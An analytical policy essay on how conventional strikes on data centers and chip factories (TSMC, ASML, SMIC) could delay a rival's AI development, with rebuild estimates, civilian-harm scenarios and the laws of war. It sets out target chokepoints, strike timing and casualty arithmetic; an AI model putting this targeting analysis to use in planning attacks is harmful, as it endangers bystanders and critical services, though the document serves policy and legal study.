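In October 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter was doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. That rate has held since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The total stock has grown faster, by about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 according to an earlier Epoch AI estimate, which means it doubled every seven months. If additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. A country that lost 90 percent of its chips would then need 8.3 months to replace them, compared with 6.5 months at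 the faster rate. China's official total has also been doubling about every nine months.

The formula assumes that companies keep ordering chips, suppliers keep delivering them, and the new chips have buildings and power. War could disrupt any of these. If the country had enough power to install only half of the new chips, replacement would take 13.4 months instead of 8.3 (9 × log₂(1 + 0.9/0.5)). The formula also doesn't account for old chips wearing out or the attacker striking again.

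### What happens when the new chips stop

If the attacker destroys the factories instead, existing models and chips keep working, but the country falls further behind its former trend every month. The table shows a hypothetical country that starts with one million chips and normally doubles its stock every nine months.

| Months after the strike | No attack | 90% of chips destroyed, factories intact | Factories destroyed, chips intact | Both |
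|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 0.1 million | 1.0 million | 0.1 million |
| 6 | 1.6 million | 0.7 million | 1.0 million | 0.1 million |
| 12 | 2.5 million | 1.6 million | 1.0 million | 0.1 million |
| 24 | 6.3 million | 5.4 million | 1.0 million | 0.1 million |
| 36 | 16.0 million | 15.1 million | 1.0 million | 0.1 million |

The strike on data centers leaves the country with fewer chips for the first 8.3 months, after which the strike on factories does. Three years after losing 90 percent of its chips, the country is about three weeks behind its former schedule. If it loses its factories for three years and production then resumes at the old rate and grows as before, it stays three years behind.

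Chips would keep arriving for a while after a strike on the fabs. Epoch AI estimates that fabs make the processor about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships, and that packaging takes place about eight weeks before shipping. If everything that had already left the fabs survived and could still be packaged, it would increase the country's stock of chips by about a third.

This makes a strike on factories a poor emergency measure. If the country were six months from completing a dangerous model when its factories were struck, the chips already in production would still leave it with 84 percent of the compute it expected to have by completion. If it were three years away, it would have only 8 percent. An attacker therefore gains most by striking the factories early, when it has the least evidence that a dangerous model is coming. Late in a race, it would have to hit the installed chips.

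### The few places that make AI chips

The production of new AI chips depends on far fewer places than installed compute does. An attacker might have to hit a few hundred sites to remove 90 percent of American AI compute, whereas a handful of companies make nearly all the hard-to-replace parts of an AI chip.

| Stage | Main companies | Position in late 2026 | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Only supplier | Netherlands |
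| Advanced processors | TSMC | About 90% of world production | Mostly Taiwan, with one fab running in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Nearly all of world production | Mostly South Korea |
| Advanced packaging for leading AI chips | TSMC | Nearly all | Mostly Taiwan |
| Processors designed in China | SMIC | Largest Chinese producer | Eastern China |

TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, makes processors designed by other companies, including NVIDIA and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* says that TSMC also essentially controls the supply of CoWoS, the packaging that leading AI chips use. An attack on Taiwan alone could therefore interrupt the supply of both processors and packaging.

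AI companies have used a smaller share of the output of processor fabs than of packaging or memory plants. In 2025 the four largest designers of AI chips used about 12 percent of the world's advanced processor wafers, the silicon discs on which fabs print chips. If an attack had destroyed half of those fabs, AI companies could in principle have kept their full supply of wafers by outbidding phone makers for the remaining output. They could not have done the same with packaging or memory, because they were already buying nearly all of the supply.

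That slack is shrinking. Epoch AI expects advanced processors to become a more serious bottleneck as NVIDIA's Rubin chips move to TSMC's 3-nanometer process. At a ceremony in Arizona in December 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told an audience including several of his largest customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you" (UA.News, *TSMC розпочала п’яту фазу чипового кампусу в Аризоні за $265 млрд*, 2026).

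### What the Arizona plants could replace

TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona on ten fabs, two packaging plants and a research center, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). Only the first fab was producing chips in late 2026. The second should start production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC Arizona expansion on Friday*. The third, which will use a more advanced process, should follow by the end of the decade, according to Trading Center's *TSMC apre il cantiere della quinta fabbrica in Arizona* (2026).

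One fab could still matter a great deal in an emergency. Epoch AI puts the world's supply of advanced wafers for 2025 at 3.2 to 3.5 million, so the four AI chip designers used about 400,000. TSMC originally planned for its first Arizona fab to make 20,000 wafers a month, or 240,000 a year. At that rate, if it made only AI chips, it could supply about 60 percent of the wafers the four designers used in 2025. Apple and AMD would have to give up their share of its output, and Apple alone expected more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026. The fab also can't make Rubin processors because it runs an older process.

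Packaging is a tighter limit. The first NVIDIA Blackwell wafers made in Arizona, in 2025, had to go to Taiwan for packaging. In June 2026 TSMC and the American packaging company Amkor signed a ten-year agreement to expand advanced packaging in Arizona (Chen, 2026, *Amkor alone cheers 10-year TSMC packaging deal in Arizona*). Until the new packaging plants open, an attack on Taiwan could leave Arizona with finished wafers and nowhere to package the chips.

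TSMC said in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it was building 13 leading-edge fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan, and adding 3-nanometer fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. An attacker would therefore have to hit a growing number of factories, though most will remain in Taiwan.

### How fabs respond to shocks

A fab is in some ways more delicate than a data center. A wafer spends months passing through hundreds of machines in nearly dust-free air, so a brief interruption can ruin many unfinished wafers, though that is a much smaller loss than ruined machines.

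On April 3, 2024, a magnitude 7.2 earthquake struck near Hualien, on Taiwan's east coast. TSMC evacuated some of its fabs, which were running on the west coast, and had to scrap some wafers. None of its most advanced lithography machines were damaged. More than 70 percent of its machines were working again within ten hours, and all of its fabs had recovered by the end of the third day. TSMC put its loss, after insurance, at about 3 billion Taiwan dollars, or less than $100 million.

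Other fabs have taken longer to recover. When a winter storm cut power to Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company took about six weeks to restore normal production. In March 2021, a fire burned about 600 square meters of the chipmaker Renesas's fab in Naka, Japan. Renesas restarted production after about four weeks and regained its former capacity after about three months. It had to replace only a small number of machines, and suppliers rushed to help.

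None of these accidents destroyed a whole fab, so they set only a lower limit on the delay an attack might cause. The Hualien earthquake in particular is a poor guide, because TSMC's engineers had designed the fabs to withstand earthquakes and the epicenter was on the other side of the island.

### How long rebuilding would take

The time TSMC takes to build a new fab is a better guide to how long replacing a destroyed one would take. The company announced its first Arizona fab in 2020, received the first machines in late 2022 and began volume production in late 2024. It expects to bring the second fab into production much faster once the building is ready. Machines were due to start arriving in the fourth quarter of 2026 (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles*), less than a year before production should begin. In Kumamoto, Japan, TSMC and its partners went from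 breaking ground to volume production in under three years, though that fab makes less advanced chips.

Wei has also said a new generation of chips takes five to seven years. That figure includes inventing the manufacturing process, which a company that is rebuilding already has. So two to four years is a reasonable guess for rebuilding one fab, if the staff survive and the machines are available.

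Getting the machines could take longest if many fabs were lost at once. ASML sold 44 of its most advanced machines in 2024. At that rate, replacing 100 destroyed machines would take more than two years, even if every other customer agreed to wait. An attack on ASML would lengthen the delay but have little immediate effect, since existing fabs could keep using their machines.

Packaging capacity can grow much faster. TSMC's CoWoS capacity rose nearly fivefold in two years, from about 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000, according to industry estimates that Epoch AI uses. TSMC did this while running its existing lines. A determined effort might therefore restore lost packaging capacity in a year or two, perhaps at sites outside Taiwan.

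### China's factories as a separate target

Chinese companies supplied less than half of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, and most of the rest came from American designers that use TSMC. The United States can restrict those imports with export controls, but to stop the domestic supply it would have to attack SMIC and other factories on the Chinese mainland.

SMIC's main fabs are in eastern cities, so they are closer to the sea than the data centers of Gansu or Guizhou. They would also be harder to rebuild than Taiwan's. SMIC relies heavily on foreign machines, and export controls already prevent it from buying the most advanced ones. After an attack, the United States would presumably press its allies not to sell SMIC replacements for the older ones either.

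China's stockpiled parts give it some protection. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, just before new American controls took effect. Such a stockpile can keep chip production going after a supplier is lost, but it doesn't help if the processor fabs are gone.

The position is reversed for China, which has few conventional weapons that can reach data centers in Ohio or Texas but lies within 200 kilometers of Taiwan. Taiwan's chip factories are therefore the part of American AI that China could attack most easily. China could also blockade the island, which would stop shipments but leave the factories intact. The loss would then last about as long as the blockade, plus the time needed to restart production.

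### Who else would pay

Most American AI chips come from Taiwan, so attacking their supply would mean attacking a third party. Extending the attack to memory chips would mean attacking South Korea, an American treaty ally, and extending it to ASML would mean attacking the Netherlands, a NATO member. A strike intended to be narrower than one on the American mainland could therefore involve more countries.

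A strike on chip factories would also disrupt the whole electronics industry. About 88 percent of the advanced wafers made in 2025 went to products other than the four designers' AI chips, mostly phones, computers and networking equipment. In the second quarter of 2026, smartphone chips provided 22 percent of TSMC's revenue and car chips another 4 percent. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that American imports from Taiwan reached $24.7 billion in December 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier.

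Even a mild shortage of chips is expensive. No fab was attacked in 2021, but the consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that carmakers would lose $210 billion of revenue that year because they couldn't get enough chips. In 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of the world's annual output. That figure is too high for an attack on fabs alone because it includes sanctions and lost trade as well as lost chips. However, an attack on the fabs could easily start such a war.

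An attack limited to packaging plants would do less harm outside the AI industry, because CoWoS plants work almost entirely for AI companies. But it would still be an attack on Taiwan, and companies could replace packaging capacity sooner than fab capacity.

China would suffer heavily too. Its electronics manufacturers buy chips from Taiwan, and its AI companies use NVIDIA processors that TSMC makes. China also claims Taiwan as its territory, so it would be destroying an industry it hopes to control.

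## How long a strike would delay AI development

A country that needs eight months to replace its chips may lose less than eight months of AI development. Its researchers can keep working with the surviving chips, the government can give more of those chips to the leading project, and better methods can make each chip more productive.

Analysts combine hardware and methods in a single measure called effective compute. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* explains that this measure counts an improvement in methods as the increase in scale that would have improved a model's performance equally. If a new method achieves the same performance with half the calculations, effective compute doubles without any new chips.

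### A model of strikes and delays

A public model from 2026, the "strike model" below, uses effective compute to estimate how long conventional attacks would delay the United States or China. It has four steps:

1. Set a target, the effective compute needed to train an AI that outperforms the best human researchers, or a superintelligence. The AI Futures Project supplied both milestones.
2. Project each country's chips. Romeo Dean's compute forecast gives the world total, and Epoch AI's data on clusters and large data centers give each country's share and its spread over sites.
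3. Estimate software progress with another AI Futures Project model, in which more compute leads to faster discovery of better methods.
4. Remove the chips an attack would destroy, run the projection again and compare the dates at which the country reaches the target.

China starts with about 14 percent of the world's AI compute, a little more than the 10 to 12 percent that Epoch AI's estimates and Chinese statistics suggest. Its share falls to 9 percent by the time of the strike, assuming the United States has partly stopped it from importing chips legally, smuggling them and renting them abroad.

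The model covers four kinds of attack. The first destroys between 50 and 90 percent of installed compute but causes little delay, because the country adds more new compute each year than it did the year before. The second destroys the leading chip and packaging plants, which removes more than 90 percent of new compute for years. If carried out early, it can cause nearly ten times as much delay as the first, but it loses most of its effect by the time there is clear evidence of dangerous models.

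Doing both adds little to the longest possible delay, but it keeps the attack effective until later in the race. The most destructive option causes by far the longest delays. It removes the factories and 90 percent of installed compute, then 90 percent of the new compute that arrives each month.

The model's headline estimate is that a strike would delay AI development by one to five years. For an attack in the last year before superintelligence, the delay was at most three years in every scenario. The longer delays presumably come from earlier attacks, when a government would have less reason to take the risk of attacking.

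The strike model's estimate of several dozen targets, including both data centers and factories, is described as conservative. It is reasonable for the largest sites, since 24 sites held 90 percent of the listed American capacity in June 2026. But the list leaves out a lot of compute, and an attacker might have to destroy 170 to 490 sites to eliminate 90 percent of the real American total. Causing the estimated delays might therefore require hitting several times as many targets, but the delays themselves would not change, because they depend on the share of compute destroyed.

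### A simpler calculation

A much simpler calculation gives similar delays. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits on AI, uses a scenario in which compute doubles every six months and research capacity doubles every twelve months. In that scenario, research speed is proportional to the square root of compute. A country that lost 90 percent of its compute would keep 32 percent of its research speed (√0.1), and one that lost 99 percent would keep 10 percent. Destroying the last few chips therefore slows research more than destroying the same number at the start.

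In the same scenario, the takeoff, the final period of rapid progress, lasts 18 months at full speed. If research speed starts at 1 and doubles every twelve months, the work done in that time is

∫₀¹⁸ 2^(t/12) dt ≈ 31.7,

or as much as 31.7 months at the starting speed. An attack at the start of the takeoff lowers the speed, so the same work takes longer.

| Attack at the start of an 18-month takeoff | Delay |
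|---|---|
| Destroy 90% of installed compute | 2 months |
| Cut the supply of new compute by 90% | 8 months |
| Both | 15 months |
| Both, and keep destroying 90% of the new compute that still arrives | 30 months |

Destroying 90 percent of installed chips would delay AI development by well under six months, which is Delaney's threshold. Attacking the chip factories would exceed the threshold with a delay of eight months, though chips that had already left the fabs would shorten it. The longest delay, two and a half years, is consistent with the strike model's maximum of three years for a late attack.

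Both calculations rely on judgments by the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes its numbers as illustrative, and nobody has measured how much a large AI developer would slow down if it lost most of its chips. The simple calculation also leaves out any research speedup from better AI.

### Giving the surviving chips to one project

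After an attack, a government could take chips from cloud customers, advertising systems and smaller developers and give them to its leading AI project. In the strike model, that project gets 90 percent of the surviving compute and of all later additions, and uses all of it for research and development. This reallocation nearly cancels the delay from the combined attack on data centers and factories.

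The strike model assumes that the leading company uses 37 percent of its compute to serve customers before the attack, which leaves 63 percent for research and development. Suppose the company has 15 percent of the country's compute. (OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's at the end of 2025.) Its research then uses about 9.5 percent of the national total. If an attack destroys 90 percent of the country's compute and the government gives the company nine-tenths of what is left for research, the company has 9 percent of the old total, about as much as its research used before.

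In the simple calculation, this cuts the delay from the combined attack to about a week, down from 15 months. An attacker who keeps destroying new compute still causes a delay of eight months, down from 30. If the attacker hits only the factories, the project finishes about eight months earlier than in peacetime. According to the strike model, a Chinese blockade of Taiwan might similarly backfire by leading the US government to give the leading American project more compute than it would otherwise have had.

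But this cancellation assumes that the government requisitions the chips only after an attack. If it believed superintelligence was near, it might requisition them earlier. With 90 percent of national compute from the start, its project would finish the 18 months of work in about eight months. The combined attack would then take away compute the project was already using and push completion back to about 18 months, a delay of ten months instead of a week.

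Reassigning chips would also be slower in practice than in the model, where it happens in the month of the attack. Engineers who wrote software for NVIDIA's chips would have to adapt it to Google's. The largest sites would be gone, and training one AI model across many small sites might take more than twice as much computing. Experiments would be easier to move, because most fit on one site. China's government has more power to requisition chips than the US government does, but its national platform has so far pooled only a small part of the country's AI compute.

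### Better methods with fewer chips

A strike can slow the discovery of new methods, but it doesn't erase what researchers already know. The length of the delay depends heavily on how fast researchers would otherwise have made those discoveries.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that pace, researchers would need about 27 months to make up for losing 90 percent of their chips through better methods alone, even if the loss didn't slow their work.

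Progress could be much faster once AI systems do all the research. The Redwood Research essay's guess is that effective compute would grow about a millionfold in the first year after a company fully automates its AI research, or tenfold every two months, if the company goes as fast as it can. If losing 90 percent of the chips cut research speed to 32 percent of its previous level, a tenfold gain would take about six months, still far less than 27 months.

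This is one researcher's median guess about something that hasn't happened, and the strike model depends on a similar idea. Its conclusion that attacks can delay superintelligence but not prevent it holds only if AI-driven research improves software very quickly. If AI tools speed up research only modestly, an attack on the factories would cause a longer delay than the model estimates. An attack on data centers alone might still matter little, since slower progress would leave more time for new chips to arrive before anyone reaches superintelligence.

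Automating research also has a disadvantage for the defender, because AI researchers need chips to run, while human researchers can keep working after a data center is destroyed. The more research AI does, the more closely the speed of research may follow the supply of compute. If research speed were fully proportional to compute, the combined attack in the simple calculation would delay AI development by 19 months instead of 15. The difference is only four months because research would also speed up more as new chips arrived.

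Another problem with testing new methods on fewer chips is that some improvements work much better in large models than in small ones. A developer that had lost its large clusters might fail to notice those improvements or be unable to confirm them. The strike model's effective-compute targets assume that a gain found at one scale carries over to others.

### A defender that keeps building

The strike model assumes that the defender will spend whatever it takes to keep to its original construction schedule. Its author acknowledges that an attack would scare off private investors and insurers, and that the results apply to a government determined to replace their money.

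That assumption greatly shortens the delay. If the country could install only half of its planned new chips, destroying 90 percent of its installed compute would delay it by nearly six months in the simple calculation instead of two. Slower growth in compute would also lengthen the delay. With compute doubling every nine months, closer to the recent rate, and the same 18-month takeoff, the delay would be nearly four months even if all the planned chips arrived.

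Getting power and electrical equipment might be a bigger obstacle to rebuilding than money. In a financial model of data centers by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the time it takes to get power affects investors' returns more than energy prices or tax incentives do. Companies that lost several campuses at once would compete for grid connections and electrical equipment, and every month of waiting would make private investment less attractive. Even if a government waived permits and paid for the buildings, transformers would still take time to make.

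Some owners could reuse the connections at their damaged sites. Others might already have halls without chips, as some Chinese companies apparently do. The country's recovery time would therefore depend partly on what was scarce before the attack.

The strike model also leaves out the loss of people. Most AI researchers work in offices far from the data centers, so an attack on the chips would probably kill few of them. The project might lose more people afterwards, if the government put it under military control and moved it to a guarded site. Foreign employees could lose their access, and others might refuse to work on a weapon. Replacing them could take longer than replacing some of the chips, which would add to the delay.

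### How far behind China is

China already does AI research with far fewer chips than the United States, which offers some evidence of how much losing compute would delay a country. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* puts the American advantage in compute at about tenfold and estimates that this amounts to a lead of one to two years. By that estimate, an attack that permanently left a country with a tenth of its compute would set it back about one to two years, which is consistent with the 15-month delay from the combined attack.

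The actual gap between the two countries' models may be much smaller. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, people once estimated it at 12 to 14 months, but it has since narrowed to roughly two or three months despite American attempts to keep compute from China. If that is right, compute matters less to a country's position than the rule suggests.

But Chinese developers, as followers, can study published research, copy methods from American companies and train on the output of American models. In the baseline scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, where the follower is six months behind, about 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from such diffusion. That figure is derived from the scenario's assumed gap and catch-up time, not measured directly.

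The small gap is therefore poor evidence that the United States could lose most of its chips and fall only two or three months behind schedule. If American developers had no one ahead of them to copy after an attack, they would have to make the remaining discoveries themselves. Unless American developers became much more secretive, China could keep learning from them after an American attack on its data centers, so the same loss of compute would delay China less than the United States.

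### What happens during the delay

A twelve-month delay caused by an attack would probably do less for safety than an agreed twelve-month pause. In the illustrative scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock*, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the takeoff proceeds at full speed and 40 percent with a twelve-month pause. The pause lowers the risk because compute stops growing while safety research continues at its normal rate.

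An attack on data centers would destroy the machines on which safety researchers test models, while new chips would keep arriving. A government trying to catch up might use every surviving chip to develop more capable AI. An attack on chip factories would come closer to stopping the growth of compute, but safety researchers would still have to compete for the remaining chips with the project the attacker wanted to slow down.

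## Civilian services and harm to bystanders

An attack on a rival's AI chips could also shut down hospital records, card payments and the AI tools that businesses use, because many data centers do all of this work in the same buildings. The number of people harmed depends on what else runs at the sites, and the harm can grow much faster than the number of chips destroyed.

### What shares a site with frontier AI

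A cloud company sells computing from the same buildings to thousands of customers. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers, 2026) mentions hospitals and the software behind water supplies, electricity and transport as possible tenants. A building can also hold servers with many different owners, an arrangement called colocation. The digital rights group SMEX explains that the landlord rents out space, power and network connections, and each tenant runs its own servers.

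Armed forces use commercial clouds too. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon contract for cloud computing, according to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from March 2026. Those four companies owned 64 percent of the listed American AI capacity in June 2026, though the contract doesn't show which of their sites, if any, are used for military work.

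A dedicated training campus has few tenants such as hospitals, which have little reason to keep their records there. Amazon built its Indiana campus for Anthropic, for example. But that campus can also run Anthropic's models for customers, so losing it could interrupt businesses that depend on those models.

Nobody seems to publish a count of dedicated and mixed sites for either country. Epoch AI named OpenAI or Anthropic as a user of at most 11 of the 35 American sites on its June list, and some of those have other users. Most of the rest belong to companies that also sell cloud services or run search engines and social networks. The smaller American sites that an attacker would need to finish reaching a 90 percent goal are therefore more likely to be mixed than the very largest campuses.

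The Chinese government steers many kinds of data center into the same hubs. AI chips provide 96 percent of the computing in Hohhot, but they use only about a third of the power if an AI server does 50 times as much computing per watt as an ordinary one. *Data Centers at Risk*, from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, claims that China plans over 300 new data centers for combined commercial and military use, but it names none. The western hubs also hold backups for customers in the east. Destroying the backups would interrupt few services at first, but customers would have no copy left if their main site failed later.

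### Two accidents

On September 26, 2025, a fire broke out at a South Korean government data center in Daejeon while workers were moving lithium-ion batteries. It burned for nearly 22 hours. According to BEST Magazine's *South Korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*, the fire destroyed 96 computer systems, and operators shut down another 551 (85 percent of the systems that stopped) to protect them from the heat.

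The government later raised the total to 709 systems. The outage disrupted postal deliveries, mobile identity cards, cremation bookings and the state's online purchasing system (Asia Business Daily, *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*). Officials first expected to recover the 96 destroyed systems within a month (Lee 2025, *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected*). After 21 days, about half of the systems were working again, including 78 percent of the top-priority ones (Asia Business Daily, *Half of NIRS Fire-Disrupted Systems Restored... 21 Days After Incident*). The last systems were restored after 95 days.

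Some users found substitutes quickly. The country's disease control agency lost its reporting system for a month, but it took urgent reports by telephone and had online forms for other diseases within a day. For the diseases it later checked, the forms recorded 3,913 cases, compared with 4,098 in the restored records.

The other accident did no physical damage. On the night of October 19, 2025, two automated programs in AWS's Northern Virginia region were updating the internet address of DynamoDB, a database service. One installed an outdated address and the other deleted it, leaving DynamoDB with none. Many other AWS services depend on DynamoDB, so they failed too.

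Engineers restored the address in under three hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the full outage lasted about 14 and a half hours because other systems had built up backlogs and had to be restarted carefully. ThousandEyes' *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. People phoning companies that run their call centers on AWS heard busy tones or silence. For about an hour and a half, some database customers in every AWS region could not run queries with their usual credentials. A strike on one region could therefore also affect users on other continents.

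### Outages and permanent losses

Servers already running in Virginia kept working throughout, and customers could resume largely as before once the software worked again. In Daejeon the servers were destroyed, so recovery depended on backups, which are copies of the data, and disaster recovery, which is a second set of machines ready to take over. All but one of the 96 destroyed systems had backups, but none had disaster recovery, according to Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters*. That helps explain why the government could save most of its data but still needed three months to restore every service.

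The system without a backup was G-Drive, where officials stored their working files. It held 858 terabytes, all of which was lost.

An attack on many sites could also destroy the spare capacity that makes recovery possible. The Strategist's *Cloud to ground* points out that operators in the Gulf moved work to other zones and regions, whereas customers with a single site would have had a total outage. Moving work is possible only while the other sites have room. Suppose a cloud company has ten equal sites, each 70 percent busy. If it loses one, the other nine can take over its work and run at 78 percent. If it loses three, the remaining seven are full. If it loses six, the remaining four can do only 57 percent of the work, and the company has to decide which customers to drop.

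Harm to customers can stay small when the first few data centers are disabled, then rise steeply as more are lost. An accident at one data center provides little evidence about that steep rise, because engineers can count on help from all the others. The rise would probably begin sooner for AI services than for ordinary websites, because AI chips are scarce and owners have few to spare.

### People at and near the site

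There seems to be no published estimate of how many people an attack on AI data centers would kill. A finished data center needs few staff for its size, but a campus that is still expanding can have thousands of construction workers on site. The death toll could therefore depend more on the hour of the attack than on the number of missiles.

For instance, suppose ten campuses have 60 staff each on the night shift, and five of them also have 2,000 construction workers each during the day. If an attack on all ten kills a tenth of the people present, it kills 60 at night or at least 1,060 during the day.

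An attacker could also warn people to leave. A warning would alert the air defenses, but the owner could not move a hall full of chips in an hour, so the attacker would lose less by warning than it would if the targets were mobile missile launchers.

Moffet and Travers note that most data centers are in less populated industrial zones because they are large and need power and water. But missiles that fail to reach their targets could cause casualties in towns far from any data center. In the earlier example of 540 missiles, 10 percent malfunction and the defenders shoot down 20 percent of the rest. That makes 54 malfunctioning missiles, some of which might crash on the way, and 97 whose debris falls along the route.

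Neighbors may also share a substation or water main with the campus and could lose power or water if a strike damages it. Even if that equipment survives, the sudden loss of a gigawatt of demand can unbalance the grid. In July 2024, a power line fault in Northern Virginia caused about 60 data centers to switch to backup power almost at once, removing 1,500 megawatts of demand. Grid operators kept the system stable, but they were dealing with a single fault in peacetime. The batteries and diesel tanks at a large campus could also burn for a long time, as the Daejeon batteries did, and send smoke over the surrounding area.

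### When a data center becomes a lawful target

International humanitarian law allows attacks only on military objectives. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, sets a two-part test for whether an object such as a building qualifies. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. China has joined the protocol, and the United States accepts the same test although it hasn't joined. Under the prevailing view, an attacker who doubts whether an object meets the test must treat it as civilian.

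These rules bind both sides, whoever started the war. The UN Charter separately governs whether a state may use force at all to stop a rival's AI project, and it allows force only in self-defense or with the Security Council's authorization.

A data center that processes military intelligence or runs targeting software clearly contributes to military action. A campus training a commercial model is a harder case. Just Security's analysis says the site itself must have a current or planned military use, and that having once trained a model the armed forces now use isn't enough. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US military academy at West Point, takes a broader view of what can be attacked. It argues that exceptionally powerful computers could qualify as military objectives by their "purpose" before any army uses them, because they could supply computing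 for battlefield simulations.

An attack to prevent superintelligence would be hard to justify under this test, because the attacker would have to show that the unfinished model was going to contribute to military action, and a speculative contribution does not count. The case would be stronger if the rival's government had taken over the project and announced military plans for it. Attacking a company that only sells chatbots would be much harder to justify, however dangerous the attacker believed its next model to be.

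The 2026 commentaries disagree on whether destroying one site offers a definite military advantage if a rival could move the work to many others. According to the Lieber Institute article, it may not, in which case the site isn't a lawful target. The Just Security article argues that there is still an advantage, but a small one, so the attack can justify less civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, holds that spare capacity elsewhere should make no difference to the assessment. An attacker could also argue that the advantage comes from the whole campaign, since hitting 50 sites may stop a project that hitting one would barely slow. Several governments do judge military advantage by the attack as a whole.

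### Which harm counts

Even an attack on a lawful target must be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law sets no ratio between the two, and lawyers disagree about what to count. For data centers, these disagreements could determine whether a strike is judged proportionate.

The United States and Israel treat an indivisible object as a single target, so when a building becomes a military objective, they don't count damage to the civilian servers inside as harm to civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization that promotes the laws of war, thinks this damage should count. If a tenth of the servers in a hall worked for the army and the rest for hospitals, an American lawyer assessing a strike could leave out the damage to the hospitals' servers, while an ICRC lawyer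 would include it. Both would have to count harm to people in and around the building, and any patients who could be expected to die because the hospitals lost their records.

The legal status of data is also unsettled. No treaty on the law of armed conflict mentions data, according to ICRC legal adviser Zhou (2026) in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict*. Zhou warns that leaving civilian data unprotected could create a significant gap. If data is not an object under that law, an attacker would have to consider only the consequences of losing G-Drive's 858 terabytes, not the loss itself.

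Indirect effects may matter most. ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* (2026) says attackers must assess all reasonably foreseeable effects, including harm to people who depend on a site for essential services. Lawyers widely agree that indirect deaths, injuries and physical damage count, but mere inconvenience does not. They have not settled whether a service that simply stops working counts as harm, and the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but nonbinding guide to the law of cyber operations, leaves the question open.

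Under the narrower reading, most of the disruption after the Daejeon fire would not count. Families who could not book a cremation and companies that could not bid for state contracts suffered no injury. The loss of the disease-reporting system would count only if an attacker could have foreseen that people would fall ill because of it.

A strike's effects on civilian services are hard to foresee because outsiders can't see what a cloud site is running. *Bombing Clouds* (Buzatu, 2026) explains that providers move work between locations according to demand and hide the details for security and commercial reasons. An attacker might destroy a hospital's records without knowing they were stored there.

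Moffet and Travers conclude that attacks on data centers are generally unlawful. They cite the *Tallinn Manual* for the view that attacking a mostly civilian data center to reach its military servers is indiscriminate if a narrower cyberattack could achieve the same aim. The *Just Security* article accepts that such a site can be a lawful target. It explains that the ICRC would require an attacker to consider narrower means that would spare the civilian servers, while the United States and Israel would not. Moffet and Travers' argument also depends on a cyberattack being available, and an attacker that had already tried one and failed could argue that it was not.

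### Precautions by the defender

The side under attack must also take feasible steps to protect its own civilians, which for data centers mainly means keeping military work away from civilian services. A government could avoid shared data centers, put its military servers in separate buildings, or at least keep them out of sites that support hospitals and banks. South Korea has a dedicated military data center, and according to Just Security, North Korean attacks on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services.

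Separating military computing from civilian services can leave an army with less computing power. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it capacity it could not get from state-owned data centers alone. If cloud companies own the most advanced AI chips, an army that uses only its own data centers may have to wait for chips or use fewer of them.

Staff at commercial data centers are civilians and are protected from attack unless they directly participate in hostilities. UNIDIR asks whether operating a data center that serves an army could count as direct participation.

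### Building far from cities

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend putting large AI data centers in remote places, much as the nuclear powers put missile silos far from major population centers. A strike would then kill fewer bystanders. A remote campus is also less useful for services that need very fast responses, so fewer of those services would share the site.

Companies can still run chatbots for their customers from a remote campus, so distance alone doesn't separate civilian services from training. To keep a site for training only, a government would need a rule and a way to check compliance. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections that would help attackers spare data centers that only run consumer services. But the chips that answer customers' questions can also generate the attempts that models learn from in reinforcement learning, so inspectors would have to check what the chips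 are being used for as well as the hardware itself.

The main objection to remote siting is that a strike with fewer deaths is easier to order, because it would face less resistance from the attacker's lawyers, allies and voters. The same paper warns that an American superintelligence project in a desert compound would be easy to observe by satellite and vulnerable to preemptive attack.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike on campuses near cities would kill 200 people and has a 1 percent chance of happening in a given year. Expected deaths are then two a year. If moving the campuses cuts the toll to 20 but the chance of a strike rises to 5 percent, expected deaths fall to one a year. The move would increase expected deaths only if a strike became more than ten times as likely.

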